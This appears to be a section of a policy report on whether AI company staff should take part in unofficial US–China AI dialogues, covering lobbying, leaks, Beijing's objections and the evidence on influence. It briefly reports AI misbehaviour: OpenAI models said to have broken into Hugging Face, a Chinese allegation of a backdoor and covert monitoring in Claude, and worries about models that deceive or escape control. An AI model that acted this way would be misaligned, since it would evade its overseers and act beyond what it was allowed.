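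An executive can also help Beijing without being asked. In September 2025, shortly before a call between Trump and Xi, Chinese companies announced a series of new AI chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* argued that the announcements were mostly marketing, perhaps meant to persuade Washington that only better Nvidia chips would tempt Chinese buyers. Nvidia had its own reasons to stress how quickly Chinese chip makers were catching up. If a negotiator heard this from Huang, it would suit Beijing, even if Huang sincerely believed it.

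### The dinner with Xi in 2023

On 15 November 2023, American executives dined with Xi in San Francisco, where he was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The hosts were the US-China Business Council, a trade group, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the digital economy dialogue.

Two days earlier, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) (the Chinese Communist Party), had written to the council about $40,000 tickets for seats at Xi's table. Gallagher accused both hosts of profiting from "selling access" to Xi, and asked for:

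- a list of everyone who had bought a ticket
- a separate list of those who had paid $40,000
- an account of how the hosts would divide the profits
- an explanation of what they had done to defend human rights in China

Gallagher asked the National Committee for the same information, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter on American Business Executives Dinner with Xi Jinping* (2023). National Review reported that he also demanded the names of the more than 300 participants after the dinner.

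The dinner supports the complaint about unequal access better than the complaint that a foreign government uses executives. Someone without $40,000 or a wealthy employer had little chance of sitting near Xi. But the ticket money went to the American hosts, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, also attended, according to the Washington Examiner. It is therefore hard to argue that the companies arranged the dinner without their government's knowledge. Gallagher asked who paid and where the money went, and the answers wouldn't have shown what any executive said to Xi.

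### The senators' letter to Huang in 2025

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Huang on 11 July 2025, before his trip to China that month, according to Reuters (2025). They asked him not to meet companies suspected of undermining US chip controls, companies working with Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or companies on the US restricted export list. They were concerned that the visit could "legitimise" firms close to the military, or involve discussion of "exploitable gaps" in the controls.

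Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025) described the trip's purpose as discussing AI cooperation. Such a trip can involve both sales and unofficial diplomacy. If a Chinese company asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, which chips it could still buy next year, a helpful answer would be ordinary customer service, but it might also show the company how to work around the export controls.

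In Nvidia's public reply, a spokesperson argued that America wins when its technology sets the global standard, and that AI software should run best on American technology. The spokesperson did not say whom Huang would meet. In their letter, the senators warned about what might happen but gave no evidence that Huang had revealed a gap in the controls on earlier trips.

### Whether access changes decisions

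A favourable decision after a meeting does not prove that the meeting worked. Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025 came just before a restriction on the H20 chip, despite the reports of a "backroom deal" mentioned in the headline of the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025).

The government reversed that decision in July, soon after Huang had met Trump. Five senior Senate Democrats expressed "grave concern" about the reversal, according to *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The meeting may have influenced the reversal, but it is hard to be confident of that without knowing what Trump had intended before they met.

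Huang's account of the H200 bargain is better evidence because it describes an opening demand, a counter-offer and a result. If it is accurate, talking to Trump halved the government's share. It doesn't show that Huang persuaded Trump to allow the sales, since Huang also said that Trump already saw them as an opportunity for the United States. Trump's permission also couldn't make Chinese customs let the chips in.

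The evidence from Beijing in May 2026 is less clear. Fudan University quotes the US trade representative as saying that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" at the summit. Trump first said the subject hadn't come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that". Trump's comments could reflect the influence of Huang, who was on the trip, or could simply be loose talk to reporters.

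Much of the advocacy that critics object to is also public. Anthropic published its paper on its own website, and in September 2025 Amodei visited Washington to argue for stricter chip controls, Transformer reported. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip exports to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). A company with that budget can make its views known without a seat in a safety dialogue, so excluding its staff would do little to reduce its influence.

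It would be more worrying if an engineer joined a safety dialogue as a technical expert and quietly pressed for a rule that favoured their employer. The public record contains no clear example of this. Most of the evidence for the lobbying argument concerns chief executives who deal with presidents and ministers, so it is weak evidence about company researchers in Track II talks.

### What defenders reply

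Defenders say that officials know what companies want and can allow for it. When Huang argues for chip sales, for example, officials are likely to remember that Nvidia sells chips. Allowing for a company's interests works fairly well for opinions, especially if officials also hear from a company with the opposite interest, but less well for facts that only one company has. An official can discount a developer's view that a test is too burdensome, but has no way to allow for a worrying result that the developer never mentioned.

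Defenders also think direct contact serves the United States. Before the Seattle forum, The Conversation argued that executives could tell Chinese leaders which kinds of hacking they found unacceptable, and that American officials would learn in advance how the Chinese might react to their proposals. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says frank talks between American business leaders and senior Chinese officials help promote US interests. Part of the committee's income comes from such contacts, so its opinion deserves a little less weight too.

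The defenders' strongest reply is that the alternatives to company staff aren't free of company money either. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs a Track II programme, has corporate supporters. Ding says that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper, including several former Biden administration officials, now work for Anthropic, and that others hope to.

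Donors usually have less influence over a delegate than employers do. A think-tank scholar who annoys one donor can often keep their job, while an engineer who contradicts their company in front of Chinese officials may not. But donors' influence is harder to see, because published lists of delegates usually name employers and not donors.

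## Objections from American security critics and from Beijing

American security critics fear that company staff who take part in talks with China will end up helping China, either by giving away knowledge or by adding to the pressure for looser chip controls. Chinese officials and commentators suspect the same companies of helping Washington hold China back.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, made the bluntest American objection in *Why the China Doves Are Wrong*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. He criticised American business leaders who were "cozying up to Beijing" for refusing to see that the Communist Party wants the United States to fail. His article was about economic dependence rather than AI talks. Other critics have made more specific arguments about what could go wrong in a meeting.

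### What company staff could give away

In 2024 IAPS described two kinds of leak. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems, or they might reveal how capable one country's systems already are, against its government's wishes. An engineer could reveal this on purpose, believing that candour builds trust, or by accident, because it is hard to discuss which research a company is paying for without hinting at what its models can do.

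IAPS gives examples of the harm. A rival that learned of strong American cyber defences might invest more in attack. If it learned that the AI systems running critical infrastructure were fragile, it would know what to target. A government might also become bolder simply because it was surer of what the other side could do.

According to IAPS, even interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. An engineer might sincerely but wrongly believe that a finding only makes models safer.

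The institute did not mention espionage against the participants, which other critics consider more serious. H.R. McMaster, a retired general and national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Defense One (2026) that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. McMaster was talking about companies in general, but attending a dialogue may make an employee easier for a foreign intelligence service to identify and approach.

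No published account describes a company employee leaking a secret at a US–China dialogue, though anyone who knew of a leak would have good reason to keep quiet. There are also much easier ways to learn about American models than attending a dialogue. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). But a delegate could reveal information about unreleased models, which no customer account can reach. The leak argument is therefore strongest against employees who know about those models, and they are the ones supporters of company involvement most want to invite.

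### The request for Mythos

Critics can point to one documented case in which a Chinese participant used an unofficial meeting to ask for a restricted model. At a closed Track II dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. US officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

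Other outlets carried the story, including The European Conservative in *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, but relied on the same *New York Times* report. The claim about Beijing's approval is the judgement of unnamed American officials, who published no evidence for it. It is plausible, since a think-tank scholar has little personal use for such a model.

The episode supports the critics in one respect, because a Chinese delegate would have had no reason to ask an American professor or retired general for Mythos, which neither could have provided. When company staff attend, the other side can ask for technology as well as discuss it. But the request failed, and American officials learned something about what China wanted.

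The request could also be innocent, because a model that finds vulnerabilities helps a country repair its own software. By August, Chinese officials feared that someone might use Mythos against them. They were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But a request made in a meeting would not show whether China wanted to defend itself or to catch up.

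A temporary US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's top models, which The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported in June, soon meant that the company could no longer decide such requests itself. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep model access off the official agenda. Conveners could adopt the same rule for unofficial talks, although they could hardly stop participants from asking privately.

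### Whom the Chinese delegates answer to

Another American objection is that Chinese delegates to unofficial dialogues answer to the state, while American delegates speak for themselves or their employers. Nextgov reports that policy analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law requiring companies to assist state intelligence work. They usually cite it in arguments about data, but the law would also make it hard for an employee of a Chinese AI developer to guarantee that an American colleague's remarks will stay private.

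Some critics apply the argument to scholars. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Stoll attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese academics to discuss the dangers of AI: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Stoll described them as closely linked to the Communist Party, partly because the party funds Tsinghua. Public money supports most leading Chinese universities, so this test would exclude nearly everyone worth inviting. A Chinese scholar with no official contacts would be more independent but could do little to influence policy.

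Chinese participants with state ties don't always speak from a script. The former senior US official who spoke to DefenseScoop described a discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons, in which a "Chinese official" proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking, and it seems very unlikely that anyone in Beijing had approved the remark. If the description of him is right, a serving official attended a meeting that the participants considered unofficial, which is what the critics complain of.

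Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives a more sympathetic account from a participant in several of these exchanges. The participant says the two sides often mean different things by AI safety. Chinese participants bring up chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while Americans worry about models that deceive people or escape control. Even so, the participant finds that most people on both sides try to be fair, and that each side will admit the other does some things better. The participant enjoys the meetings, which may make the account more favorable.

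The best reply is that a dialogue doesn't depend on the delegates being equally free. Brookings attributes the survival of its dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than trust. Even if Americans assume that every Chinese delegate will report to the government and may be following instructions, they can still learn what the instructions are. But American companies should then send people who know exactly what they may disclose.

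### Safety talks and chip controls

Chris McGuire, the critic with the most direct experience of the official side, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to obtain technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

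The Chinese government's statement partly confirms this. PBS reported at the time that the foreign ministry had "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions, though the ministry also acknowledged that AI poses risks. *MAD problem*, a 2026 magazine article, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. In the same article, Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated concern about safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad".

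Another explanation for the choice of diplomats is that Beijing, according to Geopolitechs, seems to have seen the AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks. That wouldn't reassure McGuire much. American diplomats complain that China broke off the climate talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it could do the same with the AI talks.

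McGuire would accept dialogue limited to safety, but he would keep export controls out of it and tighten them at the same time. In May 2026 he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then have more to fear from American models, and so more reason to accept limits on both countries. Singer, who is friendlier to talks, also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

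Others expect pressure to have the opposite effect. The news site Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo arguing that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. The two sides disagree mostly about how Beijing reacts to falling behind, and nobody has good evidence on that. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers already believe Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large; to them, McGuire's plan would look like an attempt to do both at once.

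This objection concerns governments, and McGuire's article makes no claim about company staff in unofficial talks. It still matters for companies because some of them want what Beijing wants. Nvidia would welcome looser controls and Anthropic would not, so McGuire would worry far more about Nvidia's participation than about Anthropic's. Excluding chip makers would not remove the concern, because the National Committee's digital economy dialogue recommended against national-security restrictions on AI chips in 2023 even though it had no Nvidia delegates.

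### An order partly defined by American companies

Beijing objects to American companies mainly over who makes the rules. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes its central claim, that American proposals for control are "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". Officials often use the account to signal policy, so the post is good evidence of official thinking, though not a government statement.

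The post also set terms for the official talks due in September. Before any substantive discussion, Washington had to prove that the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits applied to its own AI companies. The two sides also had to agree on what counts as a real security threat and what is merely competition. The talks opened in New York three weeks later, so the terms were probably a bargaining position.

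The complaint has some substance. American developers run most of the safety tests on American models and largely decide what counts as a good test. If the two governments exchange best practices for testing, much of what the American side brings will have started as company policy. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why OpenAI's idea of a dangerous model should apply to DeepSeek.

China would have trouble meeting its own standard on disclosure, though. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026).

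American participants in Track II talks have answered the charge that their country doesn't regulate AI by pointing to California's frontier model law, SB 53, and to federal consumer protection rules that already cover AI. They also say the two countries could compare tests and standards without sharing their models. This only partly addresses Chinese concerns. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts see joint testing as a possible channel for spying on Chinese developers. These experts would not accept inspection of a model's internal workings, but commitments are hard to verify without inspection.

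Beijing is also wary of settling AI rules with Washington alone, because it presents itself as a voice for developing countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but not the United States. A private arrangement between American developers and a few Chinese counterparts would fit badly with that effort, even if its safety advice was sound.

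### The quarrel with Anthropic

Yuyuantantian chose Anthropic as its example because the company was already in a long dispute with China. In 2025 Anthropic cut off services to Chinese-controlled companies, citing American national security. Bloomberg reports that the cutoff doesn't seem to have stopped Chinese firms from using its products. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of gaining illicit access to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba had not responded when the August post appeared.

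China has made accusations of its own. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally, according to Xiao. The August post accused Claude of covert monitoring and of sending out website addresses without permission. Anthropic had not replied to Bloomberg's request for comment when the article appeared. Chinese officials were thus complaining that they could not use Anthropic's best model while state-linked bodies warned that the company's products were unsafe. The two complaints can be consistent, since a government that distrusts a model has more reason to examine it.

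The commercial dispute has become a diplomatic one. In August, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were preparing possible responses in case Washington punished Chinese developers. The options included sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a Chinese restricted list. The same people said no immediate action was planned. Because Anthropic might face Chinese sanctions, an employee who took part in a dialogue would now find it hard to be seen as a neutral technical expert.

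### How China received the calls to slow down

Chinese reactions to company proposals got worse over 2026. In January, Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of advanced AI. A popular Chinese technology account on WeChat summarised it faithfully and with some admiration, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). In July, employees of American labs asked for ways to pace AI development, but Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

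On 12 September Amodei published another essay, in which he called on the industry to slow down and accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The timing was unfortunate because American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and Xi was due in Washington within two weeks.

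The foreign ministry's reply was fairly restrained. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for everyone to work together and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". State media were harsher. A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The headline of Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accuses America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script, and the commentary treats the slowdown as a disguise for containing China.

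Stan (2026) also reports, in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. This looks like a mix-up, because the ministry had used nearly the same words about the accusations of copying on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

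Chinese critics gave different accounts of Amodei's motives. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) cited the company's business concerns, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, according to Stan, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, thought the company had become closer to an arm of the state. He argued that an AI company turns into "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as decisive for national security. American critics make much the same argument about Chinese firms and the 2017 intelligence law.

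Chinese engineers were also angry, and their anger may affect unofficial dialogues more than an editorial does. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic's control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found that Chinese technologists online mostly supported the post. Organizers of technical dialogues would want such people to attend, but some of them now see the Americans they would meet as enemies.

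Zhang thinks Chinese analysts misread Amodei because they look for a commercial or political plot and overlook the possibility that he believes what he writes. That seems right, but his sincerity doesn't remove a practical difficulty that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised with the Associated Press. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while it restricts China's computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's essay called for both, which made it easy for Beijing to dismiss the call for safety cooperation along with the call for restrictions.

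### Chinese scholars who want narrow talks

Several Chinese scholars still want talks, on narrower terms than either Amodei or Yuyuantantian proposed. AI Safety in China collected their views around Trump's visit in May 2026 and cautioned that these views are not official policy, although they help shape the debate inside China.

Xiao Qian, who criticised Anthropic in September, is among the most supportive of dialogue. She calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers limited subjects where the two countries' interests overlap, such as methods for testing models, parallel exercises and warnings about incidents. That month, she asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. She also wanted safe places to meet, online or in third countries, where experts could disagree without causing trouble for themselves or their companies.

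Xiao argues for including company people because of what she calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety groups have much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act on it. She wants regular channels between the two, starting with emergency contacts at government agencies. As an example of cooperation without diplomacy, she cites an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which helped to contain OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face in July. She also criticises her own government for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which let Americans propose most of the topics.

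Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the agreement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. He would also add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the governments would have to agree on specific red lines. Diplomats and soldiers could do most of that work, but discussing his other subjects, such as AI agents that escape control, would require people who build models.

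Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets the firmest conditions. She says exchanges must be reciprocal, stick to high-risk subjects and leave room for developing countries. She would accept mutual exchange on incident reports and red-team testing, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific contacts. Her complaint is close to Yuyuantantian's, but she also says what China might agree to.

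These conditions allow American company staff to take part, but they rule out a meeting at which a developer presents its own safety policy as the standard and asks the Chinese side to adopt it. A comparison of how an American and a Chinese lab test for the same danger would satisfy all three scholars, provided the Chinese lab took part.

### What Washington could learn

Some former American officials answer the security critics by arguing that talks serve US security. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talking to Chinese officials about AI is a form of self-preservation. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), Chu said that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. Without them, she asked, how would Americans understand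 China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them?

Chu was defending talks between governments, but the argument also applies to unofficial talks, and engineers might learn more than diplomats would. An engineer from a frontier developer could probably tell from a few detailed answers whether a Chinese lab tests its models for dangerous abilities. However, Chinese opponents of joint testing fear the exploitation of vulnerabilities that Chu mentioned, so an argument that reassures sceptics in Washington may frighten the people in China whose cooperation is needed.

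Thorbecke makes a gentler version of the case, in which each government needs only enough information to know that the other takes the risks seriously. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects that leaders who do not know this will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win the race. On this view, what each side learns would reassure it rather than help it attack. But the same facts could serve either purpose, and a delegate cannot control how a government uses them.

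The bigger weakness in the argument that Americans learn from the dialogues is that few Chinese developers take part. Engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic who meet only professors and policy experts can reveal much about unreleased American models but learn little about unreleased Chinese ones. Inviting more American companies would worsen that imbalance unless Chinese companies came too.

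## Whether unofficial talks have changed what governments do

Supporters and critics of company participation both assume that unofficial talks can affect policy. If governments ignored the talks, a seat for OpenAI or Nvidia would do little good or harm. Some participants and former officials credit the talks with results, but the quality of their evidence varies a lot.

A government adopts a dialogue's recommendation when it later does what the dialogue proposed, for whatever reason. The dialogue has influence only if the government acted partly because of it. Anyone can check adoption against public announcements, but influence is much harder to establish because a sensible idea usually has several supporters and officials may have settled on it before the experts met.

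### The nuclear understanding of 2024

The best-known claim is that unofficial talks helped Biden and Xi agree, at their November 2024 meeting in Lima, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that the understanding "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track II talks.

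The Brookings–Tsinghua teams reached the idea before the presidents announced it. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of their exercises, recalled that even their first attempt at using scenarios included nuclear weapons. By early 2024, according to Brookings, the teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use such weapons. Before the official talks in Geneva that May, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended the same principle to the two governments as something they could agree on early.

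Participants differ in how much credit they claim for the dialogue. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of a webinar held two months after the Lima meeting. In it Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the team was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue had found agreement. He did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped to pay for the dialogue, went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing fits, since the teams published their glossary in August 2024, but he probably gives a list of definitions too much credit.

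The US government did not need a think tank to suggest the idea. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop". In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the White House would seek a global accord that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human taking part in the decision, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. Washington had also been pressing Beijing for months to hold nuclear talks, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

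If the dialogue made a difference, it probably did so on the Chinese side. A year before Lima, though, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that Beijing had already shown signs of being willing to renounce AI control of nuclear weapons. Still, something must have changed during that year, because the presidents had not agreed on the point at Woodside. A reporter in Lima also pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document in Seoul with a similar rule.

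Sullivan would not explain the change. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making and left reporters to "fill in the gaps". He didn't mention unofficial talks when he discussed the agreement, but that omission proves little, because a national security adviser was unlikely to credit a think tank at a president's last summit with Xi.

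MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already favoured the restraint for its own reasons, which would leave less room for the dialogue to have mattered. Even if they are right, Chinese officials who had heard from Tsinghua's experts what the Americans meant by human control might have agreed to the wording sooner, or with less suspicion. Shanahan's "only possible" is too strong for the evidence, but the dialogue may well have made it easier for Beijing to accept something that Washington already wanted.

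No published account mentions a developer's employee taking part in these discussions. The closest link to industry is Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. At the webinar he said he had taken part in 11 conversations, the total number of rounds so far, so he probably kept attending after he left Brookings for the Forum. His knowledge of AI may have helped, but the teams had to agree on who should decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which doesn't require experience training commercial models.

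The statement also led to little at first. Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would act on it. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories suggested that Washington build on it with official talks about military AI. The presidents' next reported pledge on the subject came in Shenzhen in November 2026, two years after Lima. Sullivan acknowledged that the statement "may sound like diplomatic low-hanging fruit" (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

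### The return of military talks in 2023

Sarah Beran's account of how the White House prepared for the return of military talks is better evidence of influence. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume those talks. Beran worked for the US government, so she knew which ideas she and her colleagues had tested in unofficial talks and what they did with the answers. Company staff play no part in her account, and they had no obvious reason to join discussions on that subject.

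It is still one person's account, and Beran gave it shortly before taking over an organisation that runs Track II dialogues. NPR quotes no Chinese official who confirms it. Beijing had also removed another obstacle to the talks by dismissing its defence minister, Li Shangfu, three weeks before the Woodside summit. China had refused to let Li meet the US defence secretary while American sanctions on him remained in place.

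These explanations don't conflict, because Beran says only that the unofficial talks helped the White House work out what renewed military contacts could look like, not that they made China want such contacts. Her claim is modest enough to be believable. In her account, the government used Track II to prepare for a negotiation it had already decided to pursue.

### Engineers and the spam report of 2011

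The closest precedent for sending company engineers to such talks is a joint project on spam by the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and the Internet Society of China. Its report, *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011), describes the project as the first effort by Chinese and American experts to work together on a major problem in cyberspace.

Nineteen of the 32 listed contributors worked for companies. The Americans included engineers and security staff from Google, AT&T and Comcast, and the Chinese came from firms such as Tencent, Sina and China Telecom. Twelve of the 19 Chinese contributors worked for companies, a far larger share than in the AI dialogues that publish participant lists. The group held about 50 meetings, in person and online, and its leaders briefed officials in Beijing and Washington during that period.

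The group recommended that network operators and email providers from both countries set up a forum for regular cooperation, and that they and policymakers voluntarily adopt 46 working practices. One practice was to remove spam as early as possible on its route, before other networks had to carry it. Another was to share complaint data across borders, so that a provider in one country could learn that its customers were sending spam to the other. Each practice was already in use at some company, and the project was meant to spread these methods more widely.

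Spam from China fell sharply before the engineers' report was published. China had regularly been among the world's five largest sources of spam, but by March 2011 it ranked 18th on one company's list and 20th on another's, according to Martin (2011), in *China starts to clean up its act*. Martin places the steepest fall towards the end of 2009, well before anyone could have read the recommendations in the spam report, whose published edition is dated June 2011.

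Other causes fit the dates better. China had started an anti-spam initiative in 2006. In mid-December 2009 the Chinese registry stopped individuals from registering web addresses ending in .cn, and researchers saw spammers change their behaviour within weeks (Hines (2010), in *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies*). Many of the spammers moved to countries with weaker rules, such as Russia. Contact between the two countries' experts may have helped over a longer period, since the Internet Society of China had met anti-spam workers in California as early as August 2004, seven years before the report (Mutual Internet Practices Association (2004), in *China Anti-Spam Initiative*).

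The effect on governments is no clearer. In January 2011 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao promised to cooperate on cybersecurity, more than a year after the spam group started work. The briefings could have encouraged that promise, but Rauscher and Zhou don't claim that they did. They say the two institutions convened the group in anticipation of such a commitment.

The engineers' contribution is clearer from what was discussed. The Chinese experts complained that some American anti-spam organisations were biased against internet addresses in China and didn't explain their decisions to the network operators. A diplomat could have passed on that complaint, but only people who worked on filtering could have judged whether it was fair and changed the filters. Many of the American experts were surprised to learn that the Chinese experts wanted industry rather than government to take the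 lead. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies later adopted the 46 practices, so even the effect on industry is uncertain.

### The companies' meetings in Geneva

The 2023 meetings in Geneva are the most direct test of what frontier developers can achieve in unofficial talks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent staff. In early November, soon after the second meeting, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British summit. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI.

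The only evidence that the meetings influenced governments is the order of events, which is suggestive. Britain had organised its summit and invited China through official channels, and the two presidents' own staff were working on the Woodside agenda. None of the accounts, including those from Firstpost and DailyAI, mentions a proposal that passed from the meetings to a government.

The meetings may have changed views or policy inside the companies, though no published account describes such a change. For example, an Anthropic researcher could have gone home with a different view of how seriously Chinese scientists took safety, and that might have affected the company's policy.

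### What became of the digital economy recommendations

The digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is a fairer test of whether unofficial talks influence governments than the famous successes are, because its delegates wrote down what they wanted before anyone knew what the governments would do.

The table covers the main AI proposals that called for a specific action and leaves out general ones, such as support for joint research. "No" means no public sign of adoption by November 2026. The September announcements on AI mention only the dialogue and the incident channel, though the governments could have agreed on more in private.

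| Year | Proposal | Adopted by November 2026? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Begin official AI talks before the Seoul summit in May 2024 | Yes, a week before the summit | Weak: the presidents had already agreed to hold talks |
| 2023 | Create a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese | Not by the governments, but Brookings and Tsinghua published one | None: their work had already begun |
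| 2023 | Start a Track 1.5 process that includes companies | No | None |
| 2023 | Avoid national-security limits on AI chip exports | No, though Washington allowed some sales | None |
| 2023 | Agree on a code of conduct with AI companies | Partly: firms from both countries signed pledges in Seoul | None |
| 2024 | Consider setting up a Chinese AI safety institute | Partly: a similar body appeared in February 2025 | Weak: others in China had promoted the idea |
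| 2024 | Bring the Chinese institute into the international network | No | None |
| 2024 | Continue the official AI talks and add topics | Only after a gap of more than two years | None |
| 2025 | Start official talks on AI safety, with a focus on testing methods | Yes, though the work on testing had barely begun | Possible, but there are stronger explanations |
| 2025 | Agree not to attack each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure | No | None |
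| 2025 | Hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control with leading labs | No | None |
| 2025 | Bring AI companies into the dialogues | No formal role in the official one | None |

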